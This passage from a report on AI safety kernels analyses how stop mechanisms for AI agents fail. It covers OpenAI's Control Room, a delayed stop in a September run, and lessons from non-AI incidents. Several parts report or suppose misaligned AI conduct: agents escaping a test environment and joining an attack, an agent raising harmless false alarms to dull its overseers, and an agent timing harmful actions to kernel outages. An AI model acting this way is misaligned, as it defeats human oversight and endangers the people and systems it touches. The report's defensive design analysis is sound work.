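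If the 30 minutes began with the alert, they ran out about 45 minutes after the breach began, and the run continued for roughly two more hours. The rule was about a month old, so some of the people involved may not have been used to it. They may also have thought it unnecessary because they expected the run to stop automatically.

A rule that people must remember at a bad moment needs an automatic backup. The kernel could start a timer with every critical alert and stop the job when the timer runs out, unless a named person has recorded that the alert is false. People would still have their 30 minutes to investigate, but the job would stop if nobody responded or if they disagreed. In September, such a timer would have ended the run at about the 45-minute mark even if nobody had acted after acknowledging the alert.

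#### How many calls the delay allowed

The table shows the effect of each part of the delay, based on an assumed rate of one call every ten seconds, though the actual agent's speed could have been quite different. It counts the alert as arriving a full 15 minutes after the breach began and compares the event with some faster responses.

| Response | Time from breach to stop | Calls |
|---|---|---|
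| The actual event: alert, acknowledgement, manual stop | 168 minutes | About 1,000 |
| The 30-minute rule, used to its limit | 45 minutes | About 270 |
| A stop order sent with the alert, taking effect in 35 seconds | 15 minutes 35 seconds | About 94 |
| The same order, taking effect instantly | 15 minutes | 90 |
| An alert after 5 minutes, with a stop order taking effect in 35 seconds | 5 minutes 35 seconds | About 34 |

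An order sent automatically with the alert would have prevented more than nine-tenths of the calls. A faster stop would then gain little, because the 35 seconds account for fewer than four of the 94 calls. Detecting the breach ten minutes earlier would prevent 60.

Faster detection may be difficult, though. Even after OpenAI's planned change, its reviewing model may check a training run only every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An agent that starts misbehaving just after a check could make 180 calls before the next one, and the average over all starting times would be about 90. Checking every five minutes would cut the average to 15 but require more computing power. A fixed rule applied to the network log can respond within seconds, which is a good reason to use such rules for any boundary that an agent must never cross.

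### What the 35 seconds cover

OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the September run. According to OpenAI, as quoted by NDTV, a job can keep getting model output for at most 35 seconds after the stop order reaches Control Room. As CIOL points out, somebody or something must first decide to intervene, so the 35 seconds are only the last term in the exposure formula. In September, detection and the decision to intervene together took more than two and a half hours.

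As Raj reports, OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, the store of recent permissions that the engines reuse. Suppose 1,000 engines each handle 200 requests a second from 20 different jobs. If the engines asked the central service about every request, it would have to answer 200,000 questions a second. If each engine instead reuses an answer for 30 seconds, it asks about each of its 20 jobs only once in that time, and the service receives about 670 questions a second. (These numbers are invented, but they show how much a cache can reduce the load.)

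The cache delays stops because an engine keeps running a job until its stored permission expires. If a stop order arrives just after the engine renews its permission, the job can run for almost the whole cache period. The average delay is about half the period. In the example, a one-second cache would cut the delay to about a second, but the service would then receive about 20,000 requests a second.

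OpenAI wants to cut the delay to zero. The service could send each stop order directly to every engine and keep the expiry time as a backup. Most stops would then take effect almost immediately, and an engine that missed the message would still stop the job when its permission ran out. The backup is important because an engine cannot distinguish a lost stop order from one that was never sent.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how often the agents make calls. One agent making a call every ten seconds could make three or four more in that time. Kahn reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 and that hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a single job ran 500 agents at the same rate, together they would make 50 calls a second, or 1,750 in 35 seconds, which is more than the lone agent would have made in the whole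 September event.

Control Room could also shorten the time to decide, which was the main problem in September. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the model that monitors a training run can now send the stop order itself if the problem is severe enough, so no reviewer has to work out whether the run should have stopped. Diario TI adds that OpenAI cites the September run as an example of its monitor detecting a problem but does not explicitly connect Control Room with the failure to stop it. The change helps only when the monitor grades a problem as severe enough, and some of OpenAI's earlier alerts were graded too low. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, so the 35 seconds are best read as a design limit.

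### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is so fast that even a prompt human decision to stop it can come after large losses. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it could not stop its software. No AI was involved, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the stop path in unusual detail and published its findings in an October 2013 order.

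Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In the days before the accident, a technician installing a new version missed one of the router's eight servers. The new version reused an old setting. On the missed server, that setting still switched on a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

The old feature once had its own stop. A counter tracked the shares it had bought or sold and stopped it when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old feature. When the market opened seven years later, the eighth server started sending small orders, and nothing stopped it when the customers' orders were complete. Knight was handling 212 customer orders, but the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

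That is an average of about 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses a second. At that rate, a stop that took effect 35 seconds after someone ordered it would still have cost about $6 million. Taking five minutes to decide whether to stop would have cost another $51 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old feature, starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened and the losses began. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading started, senior staff quickly noticed that one of the firm's accounts was filling up with shares.

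The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate of growth, they would have passed the limit in the first second. The monitoring tool showed positions but not limits, and it depended entirely on a person to notice a problem. A simple automatic rule that refused new orders above the limit would have greatly reduced the damage.

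Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They believed the new version was at fault, so they removed it from the seven servers where the technician had installed it correctly. Those servers went back to the old version, which contained the same faulty feature, and the problem got worse. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedures for such an incident. When nobody understands what an automated system is doing, it is usually safest to cut it off before looking for the cause, but Knight had no rule requiring this.

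### Why a stop fails on demand

The two cases have several causes in common, and a stop path for AI agents is open to some others as well.

#### A broken link that nobody has tested

A stop path works only if every link in it works. Suppose it has six links (the detector, the grading, the decision, the order, the lookup of the job and the refusal) and each works 98% of the time. If they fail independently, the whole path works with probability

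0.98⁶ ≈ 89%

so it fails about once in every nine demands, although each link looks reliable.

People tend to notice faults in the links they use every day. If alerts stop arriving, somebody will probably notice within a week. The link that turns a critical alert into a stop may go unused for months, so it can stay broken that long without anyone noticing. In September the alert and the paging worked but the automatic stop did not, which fits this pattern but also fits other explanations. Knight's counter is a clearer example because it had been in the wrong place for seven years.

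Control Room's permission check runs constantly, so researchers would complain within minutes if it started refusing everything. But if it started approving everything, nobody would notice until a stop failed. The only way to find that fault before then is to test it by stopping a real job and checking that it has stopped.

The kernel should also confirm that every stop worked. After sending an order, it can check the engine's and the network's records and raise a new alert if there is any activity after a minute. OpenAI's staff would have been much less confused if they had received the message "stop ordered, job still running".

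#### Unclear authority

People hesitate to stop something expensive when they aren't sure the decision is theirs. Since August, OpenAI has paged its safety, security and research teams together. This makes a response likely, but each team may assume another is dealing with the problem. One named person on each shift should be responsible for deciding whether to stop the job, and anyone who is paged should have the power to stop it without asking.

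Acting early is better because a frozen job can usually resume with little lost if the alarm was false, whereas exposure grows with every call while the kernel waits. The research team has the most to lose from a pause and usually knows the job best, so it can easily dominate the discussion. Asking the team for evidence that the alert is false is reasonable, but the kernel should not require the team's consent to stop the job.

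#### A stop that depends on the job

Many programs shut down only if they cooperate. An operating system can send a program a request to exit, which gives it time to save its work, but the program may ignore the request or be too busy to handle it. Experiment code often works similarly, checking between steps whether someone has asked it to stop. If an agent's turn lasts 40 minutes and the code checks only between turns, the agent can make 240 more calls after the order to stop, even though every part of the program is working as intended.

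The code may also treat the stop as a routine error. Programmers commonly have programs retry failed requests, which is sensible when the network is unreliable. If a stopped job looks like the same kind of failure, the program keeps retrying or starts a fresh session with a different model.

Control Room avoids this because the engine refuses each retry, whatever the code does. But a program that no longer needs the model can keep acting until it finishes, unless the kernel also freezes the machine or cuts its network. In the airline example, finishing took 32 minutes.

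#### Copies out of the kernel's reach

A stop may halt one copy of a job and miss another. The simplest case is a restart. If a scheduler relaunches a stopped job, the job may register under a new identifier that is not on the list of stopped jobs. The latch should therefore apply to something that survives a restart, such as the safety case or the account that launched the job, and the service should refuse new registrations under it until someone resets the latch.

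Engines that run without the check are another gap. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI keeps searching for such engines. The exposure formula should include the time between searches, because if a search finds unregistered engines once an hour, a job on one of them may run for an hour before a stop can reach it.

The kernel has no control over other people's computers. The July attack involved compromised accounts on four outside services, according to TechSpot. Refusing model output ends the agents' part in such an attack, but it doesn't remove a program they left running in someone else's account. The company then has to ask the owner of each service for help, which could take hours or days.

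An agent that can reach an outside model has a source of model output that Control Room does not govern. The agent in the September run could send questions to another chatbot, though its queries seem to have been trivial and there is no sign that it used the chatbot to keep itself going. Once a job has reached the internet, a kernel at the inference engine is no longer enough, and the stop order should cut the job's network connection at the same time.

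## Stops that should not have happened or that cause harm

A safety kernel can also cause harm when it activates. It may act on a false reading, respond in a way that makes things worse, or halt everything because the kernel itself has failed. Sometimes a person triggers it on purpose.

### MCAS and its single sensor

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A year later, Indonesia's accident investigators attributed the crash to more than one factor, according to Bellamy (2019). One main factor was MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

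The 737 MAX has heavier engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tend to pitch the nose up. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft feel like an older 737 to its pilots. MCAS operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. It is not strictly a safety kernel, but it has a detector, a threshold and an action it takes without pilot approval. The detector is a small vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

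The aircraft has two of these vanes, but MCAS relied on one. On the Lion Air aircraft, that vane was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS therefore pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots raised it, but MCAS was still receiving the false reading and pushed it down again.

Boeing relied on pilots to handle a false activation of MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also had not examined the effects of repeated false activations. It left MCAS out of the crew manuals because it assumed that pilots would rarely, if ever, experience it, so the crew had to diagnose a system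 they had not read about. When a safety kernel trips, operators should immediately be able to see that it has tripped and on what evidence.

#### When sensors disagree

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that investigators listed reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. Comparing both vanes would have revealed that one was wrong, but not which one. The system then needs a default, which should depend on which mistake is worse. Doing nothing would have been better in this case, because without MCAS the aircraft handled differently from an older 737, which is much less dangerous than an unwanted dive. A reactor whose temperature readings disagree, however, should usually shut down.

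A third sensor lets a system use the middle reading, which one faulty sensor can't shift far, however wrong that sensor is. If three vanes read 4, 5 and 25 degrees, the middle reading is 5, while the average is 11.3, which is wrong enough to cause trouble.

When a safety kernel's detectors disagree, the cause may be a fault or tampering. Suppose the network log shows a large transfer leaving the storage agent's machine, but the storage service has no record that anyone read the customer table. One of the logs may be faulty, or the agent may have altered one. The kernel should take a step that is easy to reverse, such as cutting the job's network connection, and call a person.

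#### Limits on repeated action

A response that is tolerable once may be disastrous when it is repeated. Suppose a kernel reacts to excessive risk by selling a tenth of a trading agent's holdings, and the price feed it relies on is stuck at a wrong figure. The first false trip costs little. After ten, the share that remains is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Anyone who assessed a single trip would have called it moderate, much as Boeing assessed MCAS without considering repeated activations.

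The kernel should have a cap on the total change it can make before a person approves more. If someone reverses the kernel's action, that is evidence that the detector may be wrong, so the same reading from the same detector should not be enough to repeat the action. The kernel could instead pause the agent and require confirmation from a second source.

A simple limit on the number of trips would be dangerous because an agent could provoke harmless ones until it had used up the limit. The cap should apply to kernel actions that change something, such as selling, deleting or restoring an old backup. Refusals of model output don't need a cap, because refusing a job repeatedly has the same effect as refusing it once.

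### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped, then almost immediately started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
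|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's cameras |
| 5.8 | The car detects a fault in its own movement and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise (2024) filed an investigation of the accident with a California regulator, including an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car had applied its rules to an inaccurate representation of the situation.

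After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on where on the car the impact occurred. It would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact. For a side impact, it chose the less drastic response of stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic. That is reasonable if a car has clipped something and can still drive.

The software located the impact by looking up where its sensors had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the relevant sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to be, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car. Exponent treats the wrong impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor.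 If either had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

By the time of the impact, the software had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but its collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Those rules still allowed the car to drive on, so recognising her more reliably would not have changed the response.

#### Checking the picture before acting on it

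The car was trying to reach what carmakers call a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee low risk. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath the car. Remote staff connected within seconds, so a brief wait would have let them look before the car moved.

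The argument can be put as an inequality. If q is the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging them and B the harm of blocking the lane, then moving is better only when

q × H < B

If dragging someone is 10,000 times worse than blocking traffic for a few minutes, the car should move only if q, the probability that moving will drag someone, is below one in 10,000. The car had just hit something that its rules treated as a person, and its sensors had lost track of that object, so no detector could have justified that much confidence that moving was safe.

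The same caution applies to anything an AI kernel does beyond stopping. Suppose a kernel halts an agent that appears to be corrupting customer orders, then restores the order database to its state an hour earlier. If a different program was responsible, the kernel deletes an hour of genuine orders and leaves that program running. The kernel can halt the agent automatically, at least where the safe-state problem allows it, but repairs should wait until a person or an independent record has confirmed what happened.

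A much cruder check stopped the car when it did. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel spun, and the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to rest. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check tested only whether the wheels were turning as they should, so it worked without identifying a pedestrian. A kernel needs a similar check on its own actions. If a restore is meant to change 200 records and has already changed 5,000, the restore should stop, whatever the original diagnosis was.

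People also have to tell each other when an automatic response has done harm. One remote worker reported seeing and hearing the bumps, but Cruise's response team first classified the event as a minor collision. The crisis team's message channel did not clearly state that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. According to the closing note from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary.

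### When the kernel itself is down

MCAS and the robotaxi acted on bad information. A kernel that gives no answer can also cause a harmful stop if its designers have made it fail closed. Designers have to choose between failing closed and failing open both for a single request and for the whole system, and the arguments are different in each case.

If the kernel's reply to a single request is late or unreadable, failing closed, which means refusing the request, is nearly always right. Refusing does little harm because the agent can usually try again a second later. Most such errors are temporary faults, but a request strange enough to crash the checking program, such as one with a file name a million characters long, is more likely than most to be an attack. If errors let requests through, anyone who learned which requests cause them could get past the kernel.

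It costs far more when the kernel is down for an hour and everything that depends on it halts. Suppose a kernel is available 99.9% of the time. Over a year of 8,760 hours, a fail-closed design blocks the governed system for

(1 − 0.999) × 8,760 = 8.76 hours

A fail-closed kernel that is available 99.9% of the time stops the AI system for nearly nine hours a year, when nothing may be wrong with the system itself. A fail-open design would keep the system running without protection for those nine hours. If the kernel also needs a network, a login service and a policy database, each available 99.9% of the time, all four are available together 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, and the stops add up to about 35 hours a year.

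A second copy of the kernel helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Both would then be down for

0.001² × 8,760 hours ≈ 32 seconds a year

But if one outage in ten has a cause that affects both copies, such as a bad update, they are down together for about 53 minutes. Shared causes account for almost all of the remaining downtime, so adding a third copy that receives the same updates would barely reduce it.

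#### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and customers can block visitors based on that score. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network.

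On 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built a file of traits for one of the company's software modules began to return duplicate entries. The module accepted at most 200 traits, well above the 60 or so it used, to limit its memory use (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded that limit, and nobody had written code to handle the error. The module crashed and brought down the proxy, the software that carries customers' traffic. Visitors started getting error pages at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic did not recover until 14:30.

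Cloudflare was still moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Nobody had chosen either behaviour. The protective module failed closed because of an unhandled error, and many systems probably come to fail closed or open in the same way.

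Cloudflare's data centres in hundreds of cities all received the same bad file, so having many sites was no protection. Staff also struggled to work out what was happening. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that its own security controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

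#### A kill switch that caused an outage

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare used a kill switch to turn off an internal tool for testing security rules. The switch disabled the rule correctly, but the older proxy then tried to read the skipped rule's result, found nothing and returned an error. For 25 minutes, the errors affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. TechInformed reports that Anthropic's Claude.ai was unavailable that morning.

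In the Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025, staff followed the written procedure for a kill switch they had used many times, but Cloudflare (2025) acknowledges that they had never applied it to that type of rule. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours kill switches, because systems will always behave in unexpected ways and operators need to be able to change that behaviour quickly. The outage is a reason to write the surrounding software so that it keeps working when a part has been stopped. For example, if a kernel stops one of five agents working on a report, the program that combines their results must not crash because one is missing.

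Both outages spread within seconds because Cloudflare sent the changes everywhere at once. A safety kernel should send a new rule or detector to a few engines first, because it can stop thousands of jobs by mistake. An order to stop one job has to be fast, and it can go to every engine immediately because at worst it stops one job by mistake.

#### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and a way to reverse them. It also reviewed what each product should do when something breaks. According to Cloudflare (2026), products should first try to "fail stale" by continuing with the last configuration that worked. If that is impossible, the product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management now fails open, which makes sense because a few extra bots do much less damage to most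 websites than an outage.

Cloudflare has also given staff backup emergency access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. It runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change reaches only one group. *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025), published after the November outage, includes similar advice to divide up applications so that one provider's failure does not spread. An AI company could likewise run several independent kernels, each governing some of its jobs, so that if one crashed, only its own jobs would halt.

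When the kernel is down, continuing to use its last known rules, or "failing stale", is a good default because a day-old list of forbidden actions is nearly as good as a current one. Failing stale is a bad default for permission to run, because an engine that kept using an old permission for an hour would miss any stop order issued in that hour. Control Room largely avoids this problem because its engines reuse a permission only briefly.

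#### OpenAI's choice

Control Room fails closed for the whole system, and Diario TI reports that it does so even when a malicious actor has disabled it. Attacking the service therefore doesn't help someone who wants an experiment to run without supervision.

The drawback is that one fault can halt research across the company. OpenAI had already accepted large interruptions of this kind. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code, and it says that meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay. Interruptions are easier to accept in research than in products, because an experiment can wait a few hours but many businesses that build on OpenAI's models cannot.

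### Stops that somebody provokes

Anyone who can trigger a safety kernel can shut down the system it guards. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that an attacker who can reach their kernel may exhaust it with requests. The kernel fails closed, so the overload lets no forbidden action through, but it still causes an outage, which they leave the operator to handle.

An attacker may be able to trigger shutdowns without access to the kernel if its detectors react to outside material. Suppose a company has an agent that answers customers' emails, and a critical alert stops the whole service until an engineer has investigated for 40 minutes. An attacker sends an email that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. Sending one every 40 minutes, or 36 a day, keeps the service down for as long as the emails continue. The attacker spends almost nothing, while the company loses the service and an engineer's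 entire day.

A stop can be correct even when an attacker provokes it on purpose. If an attacker's email persuades the agent to start copying customer records, the agent is compromised and should be stopped. The stop is spurious when the agent has only read an alarming message and ignored it. Detectors should therefore give much more weight to what the agent does than to what it reads.

The company can also limit how much each stop shuts down. If the agent handles every email in a separate session with access to one customer's account, the kernel can stop that session and leave the others running. The company should quarantine the email that triggered the stop, because an agent that restarts and reads it again will trigger another. A limit on how many requests each job may send keeps one job from using up the kernel's capacity, and a reserved channel for stop orders keeps them from waiting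 behind those requests. The kernel also has to verify who sent a stop order, or an outsider could stop the agent by sending one.

#### Teaching people to ignore the alarm

An attacker may care more about getting staff to ignore alerts than about causing an outage. Suppose a detector raises one real critical alert a month, and an attacker adds 20 false ones a day. Only about one alert in 600 is then real. At five minutes each, the false alerts take up 100 minutes a day, and after a few weeks the people on call will probably close them after a glance or ask for a higher threshold. The attacker can then begin the intended theft. In principle, a misaligned agent could do the same by setting off alarms with actions that prove harmless when checked.

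Ordinary mistakes have the same effect without an attacker, and even an accurate detector makes many of them, as the base-rate calculation shows. Unnecessary stops can also influence the design. Before the October crash, Cruise had faced intense criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests this pressure may help explain why the company built a car that moved off so quickly after a collision. Uber had a related worry when it suppressed emergency braking in its test cars.

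The people who investigate a spurious trip should record which detector caused it and why. If one detector causes most spurious trips, engineers can repair it, or limit it to paging a person for a fixed period while the other detectors keep the power to stop the job. Raising every detector's threshold is quicker, but it helps an attacker who set off false alarms to make the system less sensitive. A sudden rise in false alarms should also count as an anomaly, because it may be the first stage of an attack.

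### When failing closed is still right

The case for failing open is strongest when critical events are rare and unrelated to the kernel's outages. Take the kernel that is down for 8.76 hours a year. Suppose that each hour of lost work costs $20,000, that the agent attempts ten critical actions a year at random times, and that each one would cost $5 million if nothing stopped it. The expected yearly costs are

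failing closed = 8.76 × $20,000 ≈ $175,000

failing open = 10 × 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

On these numbers, failing open is cheaper by $125,000 a year. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption "at random times". An attacker can wait for an outage or cause one, and a capable agent might do the same. One critical action timed this way costs $5 million, so a 2.5% chance of one each year would cancel the saving. It would be hard to show that the chance is lower than that for an agent that can run code on a company's network.

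The argument for failing open is that fail-closed designs also weaken protection, but less visibly. After a nine-hour outage, managers under pressure may have engineers build a way around the kernel, and a bypass meant for emergencies may stay open for months. A planned fail-open mode is at least logged and temporary. This objection is serious where outages are long and frequent, but making the kernel more reliable and deciding in advance which actions can continue without it is a better answer than leaving dangerous actions unguarded.

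Few systems need to treat all their actions the same way when the kernel is down. An agent can often keep reading files, for example, if its outside connections are blocked. The table gives a default for some of the systems discussed so far.

| Governed system | Cost of failing closed | Risk of failing open | Better default when the kernel is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research job using a frontier model | Delayed experiments | An unsupervised agent that can run code | Closed |
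| Agent that pays invoices | Late payments | Money sent to a thief | Closed for payments, open for reading invoices |
| Agent that answers customers' emails | Slower replies | Leaked personal data | Closed, with staff answering urgent messages |
| Bot scoring for websites | Websites go down | More automated visitors for a few hours | Last working settings, then open |
| Ventilator | The patient gets no air | Air pressure may go too high | A simple backup controller |

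Failing closed is right when the system can stop safely, the work can wait and the harm from an unguarded action would be permanent. It is also right, even if it causes considerable disruption, when the governed system or an attacker could bring the kernel down. An operator who chooses to fail closed has to look after the kernel as carefully as the service it can stop. If a company keeps an engineer on call all night for its website but nobody for the kernel, a kernel crash at two in the morning will leave the website's agents idle until people come to work.

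## Who can override the kernel and how the system is restarted

People hold four separate powers over a safety kernel. They can order a stop themselves, inhibit the kernel before it fires, cancel a trip while it is in force, and reset the kernel after dealing with the cause. Giving all four to whoever has the administrator's password is risky, because some mistakes with these powers are much worse than others. A needless stop loses the company a few hours of work, but inhibiting the kernel or canceling a correct trip removes the protection when the company may be about to need it.

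Cancelling and resetting both end a stop. A person cancels a trip because they think the kernel was wrong, and resets the kernel because they have found and removed the cause of the trip. The table gives a sensible allocation of these powers for critical trips of a kernel that governs AI agents.

| Power | Who should hold it | How many must agree | How long it lasts | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
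| Order a stop | Anyone who works on the job or watches it | One | Until a reset | Name, time and job; the reason can follow later |
| Inhibit the kernel in advance | Safety engineers outside the job's team | Two | A few hours, with an automatic end | The detector, the job, the reason and the temporary protection |
| Cancel a trip | The safety engineer on call | Two, or one if the stop itself is endangering someone | That trip only | The readings on the screen and the reason for distrusting the detector |
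| Reset after a trip | A safety manager and an engineer from the job's team | Two, from different teams | Until the next trip | The cause, the repair and the test of the repair |

Engineers sometimes have good reason to inhibit a detector, for example when they copy dummy customer records out of the company to test a new network rule. The inhibit should cover one detector and one job, and it should expire automatically. If someone sets an inhibit for an afternoon and forgets it until the next day, the job is unprotected for longer than a year of crashes would leave it with a kernel that is available 99.9% of the time.

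### Why one person can stop a job but not restart it

The main reason to make stopping easy and restarting hard is that a wrong restart may let a theft of records continue, and stolen records can't be taken back. A wrong stop usually just wastes some time and can be fixed with a reset. But the number of people involved also affects whether a stop or restart happens at all.

Suppose five people can act on an alert, and each has a 70% chance of answering a page at night. At least one answers 99.8% of the time, at least two 96.9% and at least three 83.7%. If a stop needed two people, it would fail about one night in 32 because fewer than two answered. If a restart needs two people and only one answers, the job waits until morning.

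Now suppose that each of the five has a 1% chance each year of abusing this authority or losing their password to a thief. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

while the chance that at least two do is about 0.1%. Requiring two people for a restart therefore makes abuse about 50 times less likely, if the two are independent. Two colleagues on the same team, with the same deadline and the same misleading summary in front of them, are not. The second person should come from another team and look at the records before hearing the first person's opinion.

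#### What a latch prevents

Stopping a job also removes the anomaly that triggered the kernel. Once the storage agent can no longer issue commands, the copying ends and the network log looks normal again. A kernel without a latch could then release the job as recovered, and the agent would start copying again, leaking a few more records each cycle before the next trip. The kernel should therefore never treat the absence of an anomaly as a reason to release a stopped job.

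Control Room keeps refusing a stopped job's requests, which acts as a simple latch. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to stops, so it is hard to tell how often the company needs to restart a job stopped by mistake.

Resetting a stopped system should not restart it. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard for machines, requires that a reset only permit a restart, so someone must start the machine in a separate step. This gives people a chance to notice that a colleague's arm is still inside the machine. For an AI agent, the reset would remove the job from the list of stopped jobs, and the restart would launch it with any new limits people have agreed on.

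Several people or automatic rules may have stopped the same job for different reasons. When factory workers service a machine, each puts a personal padlock on the power switch, so the machine cannot start until the last worker has removed theirs. A kernel can similarly keep a separate entry for each stop order. If a network rule and a security engineer have both stopped the storage agent, clearing the network alert leaves the engineer's stop in force.

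### The brakes that Uber suppressed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

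By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent, but it held back the brakes for one second. Uber's engineers programmed this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking hard. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

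The delay mattered a great deal. When it began, the car was travelling at about 19.2 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from her. If its brakes had taken hold at once and slowed it by 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been about

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

or 17 miles per hour, which pedestrians survive far more often.

Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

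The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Both inhibits relied on that operator. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the car gave no signal during the second in which it held back the brakes.

In the terms of the table, Uber's action suppression was an inhibit with no expiry that covered every emergency. The worry behind it was reasonable, but there were better responses, such as starting to brake gently while the software checked the hazard. A kernel for an AI agent can similarly hold outgoing files for a minute, which delays a legitimate export slightly and stops a theft. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's braking on.

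### The cooling that operators cut back at Three Mile Island

Uber's engineers weakened a protective system before it was needed. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back a protective system that had already started and was working correctly. That system added cooling water instead of stopping something, but the operators used the same power as a person who cancels an automatic shutdown.

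Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failure led the plant's second reactor to shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and sent some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor.

The operators did not realise that the valve was open. A light on the control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the plant had sent the valve a signal to open. They also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the system under pressure. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely.

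Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, the operators had shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

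In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency water, as later happened with the same kind of valve at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing that operators needed clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before its accident. A record of each cancelled trip is therefore of little use unless somebody reads it and tells the other people who run the same system.

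### What an operator must see before cancelling

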